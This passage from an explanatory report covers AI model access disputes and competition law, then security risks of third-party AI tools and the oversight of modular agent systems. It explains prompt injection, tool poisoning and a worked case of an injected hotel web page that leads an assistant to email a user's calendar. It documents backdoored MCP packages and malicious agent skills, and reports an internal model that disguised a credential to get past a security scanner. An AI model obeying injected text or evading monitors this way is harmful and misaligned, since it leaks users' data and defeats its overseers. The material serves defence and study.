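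The same events would also fit a negotiation in which OpenAI used the threat to get better terms. TechCrunch, which Clubic cites, speculated that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX hoped to sell it computing capacity. If the text of the agreement includes audits and limits on storing the models' output, that would support OpenAI's account, while a new price or a contract for data centres would suggest a negotiation over terms.

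Developers do not always cut off products owned by their rivals. Anthropic had refused to supply Windsurf under OpenAI, but when SpaceX bought Cursor, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). SpaceX competes with Anthropic through Grok, but Anthropic also reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres, and this dependence gives it good reason to keep supplying Cursor.

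### What European law requires

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids companies to abuse a dominant position. A company is usually dominant if it has enough market power to act largely independently of competitors and customers, and one with a lasting market share above 50% is presumed to be dominant. A company that isn't dominant can generally refuse to serve a customer.

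Even dominant companies have had wide freedom to refuse to deal with other companies. In the *Bronner* case of 1998, a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice held that such a refusal is abusive only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the company seeking access, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable, with no real or potential substitute. The developer of a coding editor that can switch from GPT to Claude almost certainly could not show that access to GPT is indispensable.

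The Court relaxed this test for open platforms in February 2025. Enel X, an Italian energy company, had asked Google to make its app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, citing security and the work needed to create a template for that type of app. Italy's competition authority fined Google about €102 million.

The Court held that indispensability doesn't matter if the dominant company developed its platform for outside companies to use as well. Refusing to connect an app can then be abusive even if the app would be viable without the platform, as long as the connection would make the app more attractive to consumers. The owner can justify a refusal if the connection would endanger the platform's security or integrity, or would be technically impossible. If the only obstacle is the lack of a template, the owner must develop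 one within a reasonable time, and may charge an appropriate fee.

This reasoning fits an AI plug-in directory well. OpenAI built its directory for outside services, so an excluded service would not have to prove that it can't survive without ChatGPT. A model API is also built for outsiders, so the same reasoning would help a company in Cursor's position. But either company would first have to show that OpenAI is dominant. That would be difficult in the market for coding models, because Claude is a strong competitor and OpenAI accounts for 5% of Cursor's traffic. It might be easier in the market for consumer assistants, depending on whether that market includes search engines and the assistants built into phones.

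OpenAI could also argue that distillation threatened its legitimate interests. European law lets a dominant company protect such interests if its response is proportionate. The long notice period and the option of using a personal API key would have helped OpenAI show that its response was proportionate. Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice, which would have been harder to defend if Anthropic had been dominant.

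The law on margin squeezes also favours outside developers. In *TeliaSonera* (2011), the Court held that a dominant supplier can abuse its position by leaving equally efficient competitors too little margin between its wholesale and retail prices, even if they could have managed without its product. An editor's developer that pays API prices while its supplier sells cheap subscriptions could make the same complaint, but only if the supplier is dominant.

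### Gatekeepers and switching

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places fixed duties on "gatekeepers", whether or not they are dominant. Gatekeepers are very large companies that the European Commission designates for particular services. A company qualifies in principle if it meets the financial thresholds and has a listed service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The list includes search engines, operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants, but has no separate category for generative AI or model APIs.

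ChatGPT could fit the list as a virtual assistant or, in part, as a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. If the Commission designated ChatGPT as a virtual assistant, OpenAI would have to give outside services free access to the same features that its own services use through ChatGPT, though it could still take measures needed to protect ChatGPT's integrity. This would help plug-in makers, but it would not clearly require OpenAI to sell its models to a rival editor. Article 6(9) of the DMA would also let users move their data to another assistant, continuously and in real time. Tech Policy Press explains that this makes leaving easier because people can use both services while they switch.

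The Data Act, another EU law, has applied to cloud services since 12 September 2025. It aims to reduce lock-in by making it easier for customers to change provider, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). The old contract stays in force during the change, and from 12 January 2027 providers cannot charge for switching, according to Mishcon de Reya. Most providers of online software must also offer open interfaces to help customers move. The rules cover non-European companies with customers in the EU, but Greenberg Traurig says it is not always clear which services count. A model API may be one of the unclear cases, because it provides computing over the internet but is more specialised than rented servers.

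Even if the Data Act covers model APIs, it would not have stopped OpenAI's plan because, as Constantin points out, it only protects customers who choose to leave a provider. Cursor's two and a half months of notice came from its contract.

### What American law requires

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on monopolies, is more favourable to suppliers. A company may normally choose its customers, and even a monopolist has only a narrow duty to deal with competitors. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three of the four ski mountains in Aspen stopped offering a joint ticket that it had sold with the fourth for years, then refused to sell lift tickets to its rival even at the full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the owner because it seemed willing to lose money to harm a competitor.

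In *Trinko* (2004) the Supreme Court placed *Aspen Skiing* at or near the outer limit of antitrust liability. Lower courts have since asked whether a company ended an existing, profitable arrangement and whether it gave up short-term profit in a way that made sense only because it weakened a rival. OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years, so Cursor could have met the first part of that test. It would have struggled with the second, because OpenAI had an explanation that didn't depend on weakening Cursor and would still have sold access at standard prices to Cursor's users, whereas the Aspen company refused to sell at any price. Cursor would also have had to prove that OpenAI held monopoly power.

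A margin squeeze is also harder to challenge in the United States. In *linkLine* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a company with no duty to supply a competitor has no duty to leave it a profitable margin either. The developer of an outside harness that can't compete with a flat-rate Claude subscription therefore has little chance of winning a margin-squeeze claim, unless Anthropic's retail prices are low enough to count as predatory.

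### Cases about access for AI assistants

Regulators have so far acted mainly where an AI assistant needs access to an older platform. In late 2025 Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business service to exclude companies whose main product is a general AI chatbot, but kept its own Meta AI in the app. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta in December 2025 to suspend the new terms while it investigated, and the European Commission opened a case covering the rest of the EU's single market. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it intended to impose interim measures too. Meta then offered to let rival chatbots in for a fee, which shifted the dispute to the price of access.

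The Commission also opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify what Google must do under the DMA. One part concerns the Android features that Google's Gemini can use and rival assistants can't. The other concerns Google's search data, including whether chatbot makers may have access to it. Google is already designated as a gatekeeper for Android and search, so the Commission didn't have to classify AI assistants first.

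In the United States, X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025 over their agreement to build ChatGPT into the iPhone's software. They claim the agreement shut other chatbots out of a valuable source of users. A federal judge in Texas refused to dismiss the case that autumn, which means only that the claims were plausible enough to proceed. In a separate case, a federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025, the court barred Google from exclusive distribution deals for Gemini and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors.

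All of these cases concern platforms that had hundreds of millions of users before chatbots became popular. Market power is much easier to show for such platforms than for a company that sells one of several similar models.

### What users gain and lose

An open strategy gives users more combinations of model and product. People liked Cursor partly because they could choose between models from competing companies, and Grok Build's stated plan is to keep supporting a variety of them. This choice also limits the damage when one supplier leaves. Because OpenAI accounted for 5% of traffic, most requests in Cursor would have gone on as before. A team that relied on GPT for everything would have been affected more, because a harness that works well with one model may do worse with another.

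A personal API key replaces only part of what users lose. According to Tom's Guide, a key would have worked in Cursor's chat and for ordinary agent tasks but not for autocomplete, background agents, automations or the command-line version. Users would also have paid OpenAI separately, since a ChatGPT subscription includes no API credit. They could instead have installed OpenAI's Codex extension in Cursor, keeping the editor but replacing its AI features with OpenAI's own.

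A closed product can be cheaper. When an outside editor resells a model, the developer and the editor each add a margin, while a company that sells both can drop one. It can also offer a flat fee, as Anthropic does for Claude Code, because it controls how the harness uses the model. Users are less likely to keep these savings if they have nowhere else to go. Competition between models gives them some protection. After losing access to Claude, Windsurf temporarily offered Gemini 2.5 Pro at three-quarters of its usual rate.

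Continuity of service depends largely on who can end the arrangement. A user of Claude Code doesn't have to worry about a dispute between Anthropic and an editor's new owner, but can't switch to another supplier within the same product if Anthropic raises the price or withdraws a feature. A user of an outside editor can change models more easily but depends on contracts between other companies. A business customer can reduce that risk by testing a second model in advance and by asking the editor's maker how much notice its suppliers must give. Windsurf got a few days' notice, and Cursor got 76 days.

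## Security risks that third-party extensions bring

A third-party tool can copy a business's email to a stranger. Having a second model ready protects the business if a supplier leaves, but it does not prevent this. All third-party software carries some risk of this kind, and AI products add to it because text from a tool can change what the model does next, and the model can act on the user's behalf.

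### Instructions and data in the same text

A phone's operating system isolates apps from one another. If a weather app displays the words "transfer all savings to this account", the banking app does nothing, because no program treats that text as a command.

An AI product's harness puts the user's request, tool descriptions and tool results into one context. Harnesses usually mark where each piece of text came from, and developers train models to treat tool results as information only. But the marks are tokens in the same input, and a model can still mistake a sentence in a web page for part of its task. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) observe in *Systematization of Knowledge* that many MCP implementations hold data, tool descriptions and executable instructions together without strong isolation.

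Prompt injection exploits this weakness. The hostile text may arrive in a tool's result, such as a web page, a shared document or an email. It may also be in the tool's description, an attack researchers call tool poisoning. A description can misrepresent the tool, imitate a trusted one, or contain instructions about other tools. Harnesses often load descriptions before the model makes any call, so a poisoned description can do harm even if the model never uses the tool.

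The model's calls also carry the user's permissions. Once a user connects a mailbox, the mail service receives requests with valid credentials and can't verify whether the user wanted them. An attacker who can't log in to the mailbox may still extract a message from it by placing text where the model will process it. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program tricked into misusing its authority.

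Outside code can also have a lot of access of its own. Kraishan (2026) notes in *Same Name, Different Server* that the code behind an MCP server's name runs with the user's credentials, file access and position on the network.

### How three ordinary tools can leak a diary

Suppose the user going to Barcelona asks an assistant to email the hotel about arriving after midnight. The assistant has a calendar tool, a web browser and an email tool, all from honest developers.

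The model first calls the calendar to find the arrival time. The calendar returns every entry for June, including a medical appointment. The model then opens the hotel's website to find an address. Somebody has added an instruction to the page for AI assistants to include the guest's full calendar with any enquiry. The model treats this as one of the hotel's requirements, copies the calendar entries into the email and sends it.

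Every tool worked as its maker intended. The leak needed private data, text from an outsider and a way to send something out, a combination that Willison has named the "lethal trifecta". The calendar supplied the diary, the added sentence prompted the model to send it, and the email tool let the model do so instead of leaving the diary in a draft that the user could read. Removing any one of the three would have prevented the leak.

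Reviewing tools one at a time doesn't reveal the risks of combining them. If a user has four tools that read private data, three that bring in text from strangers and two that send messages, there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways to combine one of each. A single email tool can do all three, since a mailbox contains private messages, accepts text from anyone and can send replies.

### What the makers of tools learn about users

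Even without an attack, a tool's maker receives some personal data. MCP keeps the full conversation with the host application, but the model writes the arguments of each call and may include more than the tool needs. If a flight search accepts a free-text note, for example, the model might add that the passenger is recovering from surgery. The maker's policies then determine how long it keeps that note and who else gets it.

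In *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem*, Yan, Ren and colleagues (2024) checked whether users of OpenAI's first plug-in store could find the plug-ins' privacy policies. Of the 1,038 plug-ins, 271 had dead links to their legal documents, and another 118 linked to pages with no legal content. Only 116 links led to a page the researchers classed as a privacy policy, although some terms of service may also have covered privacy.

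They also found that outsiders could get data from the services behind 173 plug-ins without going through ChatGPT. Of those services, 141 had no login of their own, and some, such as a public weather forecast, may not need one. The other 32 were supposed to require further authentication, but 24 returned data without it, and eight did so when the researchers supplied a token from the plug-in's own configuration file.

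Yan and colleagues could read the configuration files of 368 plug-ins and counted this as a leak. Anderson had seen the same openness as a benefit. A readable file is harmful mainly if it contains a secret or points to an unprotected service. In 69 cases, details such as the plug-in's name differed between the file and the store. Some developers may have forgotten to update one of the two, while others may have wanted a better place in the store's alphabetical list.

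When the researchers reported the problems, OpenAI's security team acknowledged them but said they were outside its responsibility. The store has since closed, so these figures are historical. The question of who has to secure an outside tool came up again with MCP.

### A census of MCP servers

Kraishan collected all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026 and could download source code for 14,353 of them. A program searched the code for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness, such as a setting that turns off authentication. It found at least one high-severity pattern in 11.14% of the servers.

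A pattern can match harmless code, so Kraishan checked 42 matches of each type by hand. The share that turned out to be real is the scanner's precision. Multiplying each type's observed rate by its precision removes the expected false alarms:

| High-severity weakness | Servers flagged | Share of 14,353 | Real problems in 42 checked | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without proper access controls | 1,373 | 9.57% | 30 | 6.83% |
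| Passes a caller's credentials on to another service | 98 | 0.68% | 33 | 0.54% |
| May run text from a request as a command | 152 | 1.06% | 7 | 0.18% |

The corrected shares add up to about 7.6%, or roughly 1,090 servers. This total counts a server twice if it has two of the weaknesses, but few do.

The correction removes false alarms but does not add the problems that the scanner missed. Kraishan also examined 120 files with no matches and found two real problems, a rate of 1.7%. The scanner went through 248,817 files, so if the 120 were typical, about 4,000 files would contain a missed problem, with sampling error giving a range of about 1,200 to 15,000. The true share of servers with a serious weakness could therefore be well above 7.6%.

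A weakness in the code also does not always lead to a successful attack. Kraishan did not run the servers, and some of them may sit on private networks that outsiders can't reach. But *Über das Netzwerk exponierte MCP-Server sind Backdoors*, from the security company Trend Micro, reports 492 servers on the internet that required no authentication from clients and did not encrypt data. The company's later *Cloud ist das neue Schlachtfeld für MCP-Sicherheit* reports that the number of exposed servers had nearly tripled.

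The scanner found no tool poisoning in any of the 14,353 servers. This is good evidence that blatant examples are rare in the registry, but a search for patterns would miss disguised instructions. A code scan also wouldn't cover the hotel's web page or show what a tool will return later, and the operator of a remote server may run different code from what it publishes.

GitHub stars, which people often use as a sign of quality, are a poor guide to security. The most popular tenth of servers had the lowest rate of high-severity matches, at 7.5%, but the second-lowest tenth had the highest, at 18.6%, and the rate rose and fell in between.

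### Servers that change after users install them

The registry held more than one version of 8,900 servers. Kraishan found that 51.1% of them had changed their description, software packages or network address between versions. For 40.6% of the 8,900 servers, at least one change was silent, meaning the names stayed the same while the text or destination changed.

Most of these silent changes are probably harmless. Any rewording of a description counts as one, and 36.4% of the servers had reworded theirs. The 370 servers (4.2%) that moved to a different host are more worrying, because a user's data then goes to a different machine. Kraishan expects that most only changed hosting companies, but neither the registry nor the user's application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

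The 51.1% also leaves out servers with only one version. The 4,547 that changed make up 21% of the whole registry. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the registry for 89 days and found a similar result, with 75.2% of servers not changing their entries in that time. Only 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, because a small group of servers accounted for most of the changes.

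Both studies miss the most important kind of change. A tool's maker can rewrite the definitions that the model receives, or alter what the tool does, without changing the registry entry. The registry holds a description of at most 100 characters, according to Bharti, and does not record the tool definitions.

Silent changes may still be a useful warning sign. Servers that made them had nearly three times the odds of a high-severity match. Kraishan attributes both to careless maintenance.

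### Two cases of malicious extensions

In September 2025 a developer published a package named postmark-mcp, which let AI applications send email through the delivery service Postmark. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package, and that the impostor built trust over 15 versions before adding a backdoor in version 1.0.16. The backdoor sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside server. OSV's public malware record, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), lists the same version.

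The security company Koi discovered the backdoor in the Postmark-MCP package and found that it took a single added line of code. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version two days later. Those dates are hard to reconcile with Koi's description of the package as part of developers' daily routine by then.

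Koi estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day, but this is a guess based on 1,500 downloads a week and the assumption that a fifth of them represent organisations that each send 10 to 50 emails a day. The email company Paubox puts the total at 1,643 downloads before the package was removed from npm, the public library that hosted it. The removal did not delete copies that people had already installed.

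The model would have written a normal email and received a normal confirmation. The attack did not have to fool the model, because the server's own code added the extra recipient to the email after the model wrote it.

ClawHub, the store for OpenClaw's skills, had a much larger problem in early 2026. Koi examined all 2,857 skills on 1 February and judged 341 malicious, 335 of them from one campaign, according to VPNCentral's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that a single account had published more than 300 skills with names such as "Yahoo Finance".

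*MalSkillBench* (2026) analysed 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, most of which were ordinary malware. It found that 607 of the 703 (86.3%) offered a useful task but told the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite first. A few targeted the model itself, including two that rewrote the agent's identity and goals.

The rate on ClawHub, about 12%, is not typical. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started from 98,380 skills and confirmed malicious behaviour in 157, or 0.16%. The two figures come from different collections and methods, and the 157 include only confirmed cases. As on ClawHub, a single actor was behind more than half of the malicious activity, so a store can remove much of the danger by finding a few very active attackers. The platforms removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them.

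### What each defence stops and costs

Developers and store owners have five main defences, and each of them misses something that another can catch.

| Defence | What it can stop | What can get past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before listing | Known malware and obvious hostile instructions | Harmful code stored elsewhere, later changes | Delay and reviewers' time |
| Signed and fixed versions | Tampering and unnoticed updates | Harmful code that the maker signs, changes on a remote server | Late security fixes |
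| Narrow permissions | Access that the tool's job doesn't require | Misuse of access that it does require | Setup work and failed tasks |
| User confirmation | Visible mistakes, such as a wrong recipient | Hidden actions, approval out of habit | Interruptions |
| Keeping untrusted text away from decisions | Commands in web pages and emails | False facts, malicious code in a tool | Less flexibility, extra model calls |

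Many MCP directories seem not to review the servers they list. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security vendor OX found no vetting across 15,465 listed servers, some of which pointed to expired domains. After its troubles, ClawHub introduced scanning by the malware service VirusTotal. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports that the store automatically approves harmless skills, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and rescans everything daily. The maintainers warned that the scanning is "not a silver bullet". OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* found that attackers soon moved the harmful part to outside websites, where the store could not scan it.

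Scanning a large store also produces false alarms. Suppose 160 of 100,000 skills are malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 144 malicious skills and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about one in eight flagged skills will be a real threat. A better detector helps a great deal. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), 83% of the flagged skills that people could classify were malicious, including 82 that hid the harmful part inside something useful. To match that rate in the example above, the scanner could wrongly flag only about 0.03% of harmless skills. Careful review also takes time, which ChatGPT's partners have complained about.

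A digital signature shows who published a version and that nobody has altered it since. Signing would not have stopped the fake Postmark package, because the impostor could have signed version 1.0.16 as well, but staying on version 1.0.15 would have. Kraishan recommends that applications save a fingerprint of each package and the address of each host, then alert the user if either changes. He also wants the registry to store tool definitions and to require new consent when a server moves.

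Bharti recommends scanning a description again as soon as its fingerprint changes. In a registry of about 19,000 servers, this would take about 39 scans a day, but it would not detect a change in a tool's behaviour. Locking software to one version can keep a user on faulty code. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes a flaw in MCP's Python toolkit that the maintainers fixed in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0. An application that stayed on an older version would remain exposed.

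Narrow permissions limit the damage when something else fails. If the calendar tool had returned only the arrival time, the email to the hotel could not have contained a medical appointment. A tool may need these limits even if its maker is honest. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites Koc and colleagues, who point out that a skill with harmless content is still risky if it grants too much authority.

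The web host Mittwald had an unintentional flaw of this kind in its MCP server, which lets customers manage their accounts through an AI assistant. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) reports that an attacker used the flaw to read customers' session tokens, which stand in for a password while someone is logged in, and compromised 56 customer projects. Tokens that allowed only a few actions would have given the attacker less access.

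Majeed and colleagues found that 77.2% of MCP applications let users switch off whole servers or tools, but 20.0% had neither a list of permitted tools nor an approval step. In those applications, a prompt injection could trigger any connected tool.

Gaire and colleagues describe human approval as the primary and often the only defence in MCP. Approval would have worked in the hotel example if the dialog had shown the full email and the user had read it. It would not have worked against the fake Postmark package, because the hidden recipient never appeared in the call. Reviewing 200 calls a day at ten seconds each would also take a person more than half an hour, and most people would start clicking "yes" without reading. Asking only before the agent sends something, makes a payment or deletes something is more realistic.

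Companies disagree about how much responsibility for the security of extensions falls on users and developers. In ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, OX reports that software built on MCP's official code would run any operating-system command that a user put in a server's settings. Anthropic replied that this was not a valid vulnerability, because the user has to approve the change. OX objected that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to find and fix the same problem. User approval is a good safeguard if the user understands what the command will do, but it offers little protection to someone following a fake tool's installation guide.

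The last defence changes the design of the harness. One model call receives only the user's request and writes a plan, such as "find the hotel's email address, then send a question about arriving after midnight". A second call, which has no tools, reads the web page and returns only an address. Ordinary software checks that the reply is an address and carries out the plan. The sentence about the diary never reaches the part of the system that decides what to send.

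The page could still supply a false address, so the user may need to check it. The plan also can't adapt to something unexpected. If the hotel's page required late arrivals to book through a form, the system would have to stop or ask the user, while an ordinary agent would fill in the form. This design suits routine tasks better than open-ended research, where the next step depends on what the model finds. The design also doesn't protect against malicious code inside a tool.

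### Whether a closed set of tools is safer

A developer could avoid many of these problems by building every tool itself. Impostors such as the fake Postmark package could not get into the product, and no outside maker could sell a tool to a less trustworthy owner. The benefit grows with the number of outside suppliers the developer replaces. If each of 20 independent makers had a 1% chance of releasing a harmful update in a given year, someone using all 20 tools would have an 18% chance of receiving at least one.

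The developer of a closed set of tools also knows every combination in advance, so it can test the model with each one before release. It can limit what the calendar sends to the browser without negotiating with another company. Fewer companies receive the user's data, but one company holds more of it, and users depend more on that company. The dispute over Cursor showed the danger of that dependence.

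But hostile text can still get in through a closed set of extensions. Bard's Gmail extension was Google's own, but anyone could send an email to a Gmail address. A first-party browser also opens pages that strangers wrote. The hotel example would work just as well if one company had made the calendar, the browser and the email tool.

First-party software can have ordinary security flaws too. Ahmed (2026), in *Claude Code Desktop Flaw Let Malicious HTML Steal Developer Credentials*, reports that a malicious HTML file could steal passwords and private keys from a developer's computer through the preview pane of Anthropic's own product, without any third-party extension.

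A closed set of tools therefore protects better against malicious suppliers, which matters most for tools that run code on the user's computer or handle passwords. It offers much less protection for an assistant that works mainly with email or the web. A first-party email tool that can read strangers' messages and send replies needs narrow permissions and confirmation as much as a third-party one does. An open product that limits what each tool can reach may be safer than a closed one that gives its own tools access to everything.

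## Whether modular systems are easier to evaluate and oversee

Narrow limits on each tool help contain an attack. Some researchers expect a larger benefit from dividing AI systems into limited parts, because people could test and supervise the parts more easily than a single program that does everything.

### Drexler's case for bounded services

The fullest version of this argument, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), predates today's products. Drexler challenged the common picture of advanced AI as one agent that pursues its own goals and rewrites itself to become more capable. He instead proposed "comprehensive AI services", in which each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document, for a person or another service.

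Some services develop new services. If a hospital needed a program to read an unusual kind of scan, development services would work out the hospital's requirements, then build and test the program. The collection of services could then do almost anything people asked, although no single service would be a general agent. Each service is "bounded" because its task is limited, even if the task requires broad knowledge. A translation service may need deep knowledge of chemistry and history, but it stops once it has translated the text it was given.

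Drexler gave several reasons why people could oversee a modular system. A finished service does not rebuild itself, so developers can test the same program that people will use. They can test one part separately and reuse it elsewhere. They can also have independently built services compete or criticise each other's proposals.

Drexler's argument relies on the boundaries between parts and does not assume that anyone would understand the inside of a neural network. A part can't pass on information it never received, however it encodes its messages. The services a system uses also give a rough idea of what it is doing. In his example, a system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food. If it used one for making neurotoxins, that could trigger a warning even if nobody could follow its reasoning.

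Drexler also suggested that a good external tool can keep a model from learning a skill itself, so that it has to use the tool, which people can watch. Later experiments have had mixed results. Houliston and colleagues' small models stopped memorising facts once there were enough facts to look up, but Toolformer got better at arithmetic even without a calculator after it learned to use one.

Drexler conceded that there is no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents. Combinations of well-tested parts could behave in unexpected ways, and good development services would make a dangerous agent easier to build. He thought somebody would probably build one unless others actively prevented it.

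### Branwen's case for systems that act

The writer Gwern Branwen takes the opposite view in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. There, "tool AI" means a whole system that only informs people, not a program that a model calls. Holden Karnofsky, whose proposal Branwen disputes, gave the example of Google Maps, which shows a route and leaves the driving to the user. An agent AI carries out the action itself.

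Branwen's argument is partly economic. Suppose a model spends ten minutes on a task and a person spends ten minutes checking the result. Making the model ten times faster cuts the total from 20 minutes to 11, and even an instant model could not cut it below ten. The faster the model, the more a company gains by removing the person. The person may also become less useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Branwen, victories increasingly came from human mistakes that the other side's program could exploit.

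Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can decide which data to collect, how long to compute and which databases or programs to consult. It can also choose only to answer, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool AI. Branwen acknowledges that the agent must first learn when not to act, which can be difficult. Vercel's agent, for example, improved after the company removed most of its tools.

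Branwen accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to continue. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that AI companies are making their models act more independently because users want it and it makes business sense.

Drexler's proposed services, however, include agents that can act on limited tasks, such as a program that books one flight for under $500 and then stops. Waiting for human approval is a drawback of systems that only advise, but much less of one for an agent that can act within fixed limits without asking. The main disagreement is whether customers will keep paying for wider limits. Drexler thought that economic and military competition rewards useful services and does not in itself require open-ended agents. Branwen thinks people want the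 finished job, so a system that makes more of the decisions will sell better.

### One general model with many narrow tools

The main AI products of 2026 combine a central model with many separate tools that it directs. This fits Drexler's claim that broadly capable systems coordinate narrower ones. A flight search tool, for example, has a narrowly bounded task, and its maker can test it without any model.

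But the part that coordinates the tools is very general. Drexler expected a bounded system to lack skills far from its task, so a vision system, for example, couldn't prove theorems. GPT-6 Astra can plan a trip, write software and find security flaws with the same weights. If a travel company builds an assistant on it, the model still has the other skills even though the company doesn't use them.

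Developers narrow a general model partly by training it to refuse some requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports how often three versions of GPT-5.6 responded to requests for advanced security work. GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of them, and the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol to 1.5%. The version available through Daybreak Blue, one of OpenAI's access tiers for approved defenders, responded to 2%. These figures don't measure how well each version can do the work. A service that can't do the work gives stronger protection than a model that refuses, because a user may find a wording that gets past the refusal.

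Current products may also lack the independent checks that Drexler wanted. When Claude Opus 5 used thousands of agents to rewrite a program, many of them were presumably copies of the same model. One copy is likely to miss some of the mistakes that another makes. The developer of an open harness can get a better check by having another company's model review the work.

Branwen was largely right that AI systems would come to take actions themselves. Current products run code, send email and choose many of the tools they use, and most of the MCP applications that Majeed and colleagues studied run tools without waiting for approval. But the tools are still separate programs, so people can still watch and control what passes between them and the core model.

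### What a record of tool calls reveals

The harness can log each tool call, check it against a limit and refuse it. If the model may spend up to $500 on a flight, ordinary software can reject a booking for $900 whatever the model's reasons for choosing it. A calculation inside the model's weights cannot be checked this way because there is no separate call to inspect.

How much a log reveals depends on the tool. A call to `searchFlights` can only search for flights, but a command-line call can do almost anything, so a reviewer has to work out what the program it runs does. Replacing many narrow tools with a few general ones, as Manus did, makes the log harder to interpret. The harness can recover some of the detail by also recording each file the program opens and each address it contacts.

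Even a complete log of tool calls doesn't contain the model's reasons. Suppose an assistant books a flight for $480 when another cost $300. The log shows the search, both prices and the booking. The model may have avoided a short connection, misread a currency or followed an instruction hidden in an airline's description, and the calls would be the same in each case.

Several acceptable calls can also add up to something the user would never approve. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised a login credential so the scanner would miss it. OpenAI paused the model after incidents like this and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions.

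In this case the model wrote in its reasoning that it wanted to get around the scanner, so logging the reasoning can reveal a purpose that the calls don't. But the core model also produces the reasoning, which may leave out something that influenced the result.

Monitoring also takes time. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. This adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity. An agent making one call every ten seconds could make 360 calls in that hour. A log reviewed this slowly is useful for investigating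 an incident, but stopping a fast one requires limits that apply before a call runs.

### Testing before later tools exist

Most test results for a flight-search tool stay valid when someone connects it to a new core model. The same is not true of a core model that is given new tools, because a model that could do little harm with its old tools may be able to do much more with the new ones.

In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by asking how much extra training computation would match the gains from tools, prompts, scaffolding and other improvements to a finished model. Most improvements were equivalent to increasing training computation more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold. Any fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of what the original training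 cost. The estimates come from published results on older models and particular benchmarks, so they don't predict how much a new tool will add today. The effect persists, however, as Astra's results in two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

OpenAI's definition of dangerous cyber capability takes tools into account. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level, explaining that "with the right tools and access", the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Testers therefore have to decide which tools are the right ones, including any outsiders might add later.

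Testers can't try every combination of tools. Twenty tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Adding one more tool creates another 20 pairs and 190 groups of three. The 124,267 public MCP projects that Tang and colleagues counted would form about 7.7 billion pairs. Most of these pairs would be harmless or pointless, but testers need some way to find the harmful ones.

A test can also be too easy to measure what a better tool adds. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, so no improvement could raise its score. OpenAI was also concerned that the test problems had appeared in the model's training data, and it built another test from 20 newer flaws.

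Testing rules published in 2025 partly account for the effect of tools and scaffolding on a model's capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for tests with the best scaffolds available at the time, and treats the results as a lower bound on what users may later get from the model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the versions that applied in 2025, required a new assessment after six months' worth of improvements in methods for drawing out a model's capabilities. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to test with the tools and scaffolding they expect people to use, and to match what malicious users could realistically achieve. Tests under any of these rules still cannot include better scaffolds released afterwards.

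A developer can leave a margin for later improvements in the harness. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60% on some test and scores 50% in the best current harness. Changing the harness often moved scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by more than ten points, so a ten-point margin might well be too small. The right margin depends on the task, and a developer can only estimate it.

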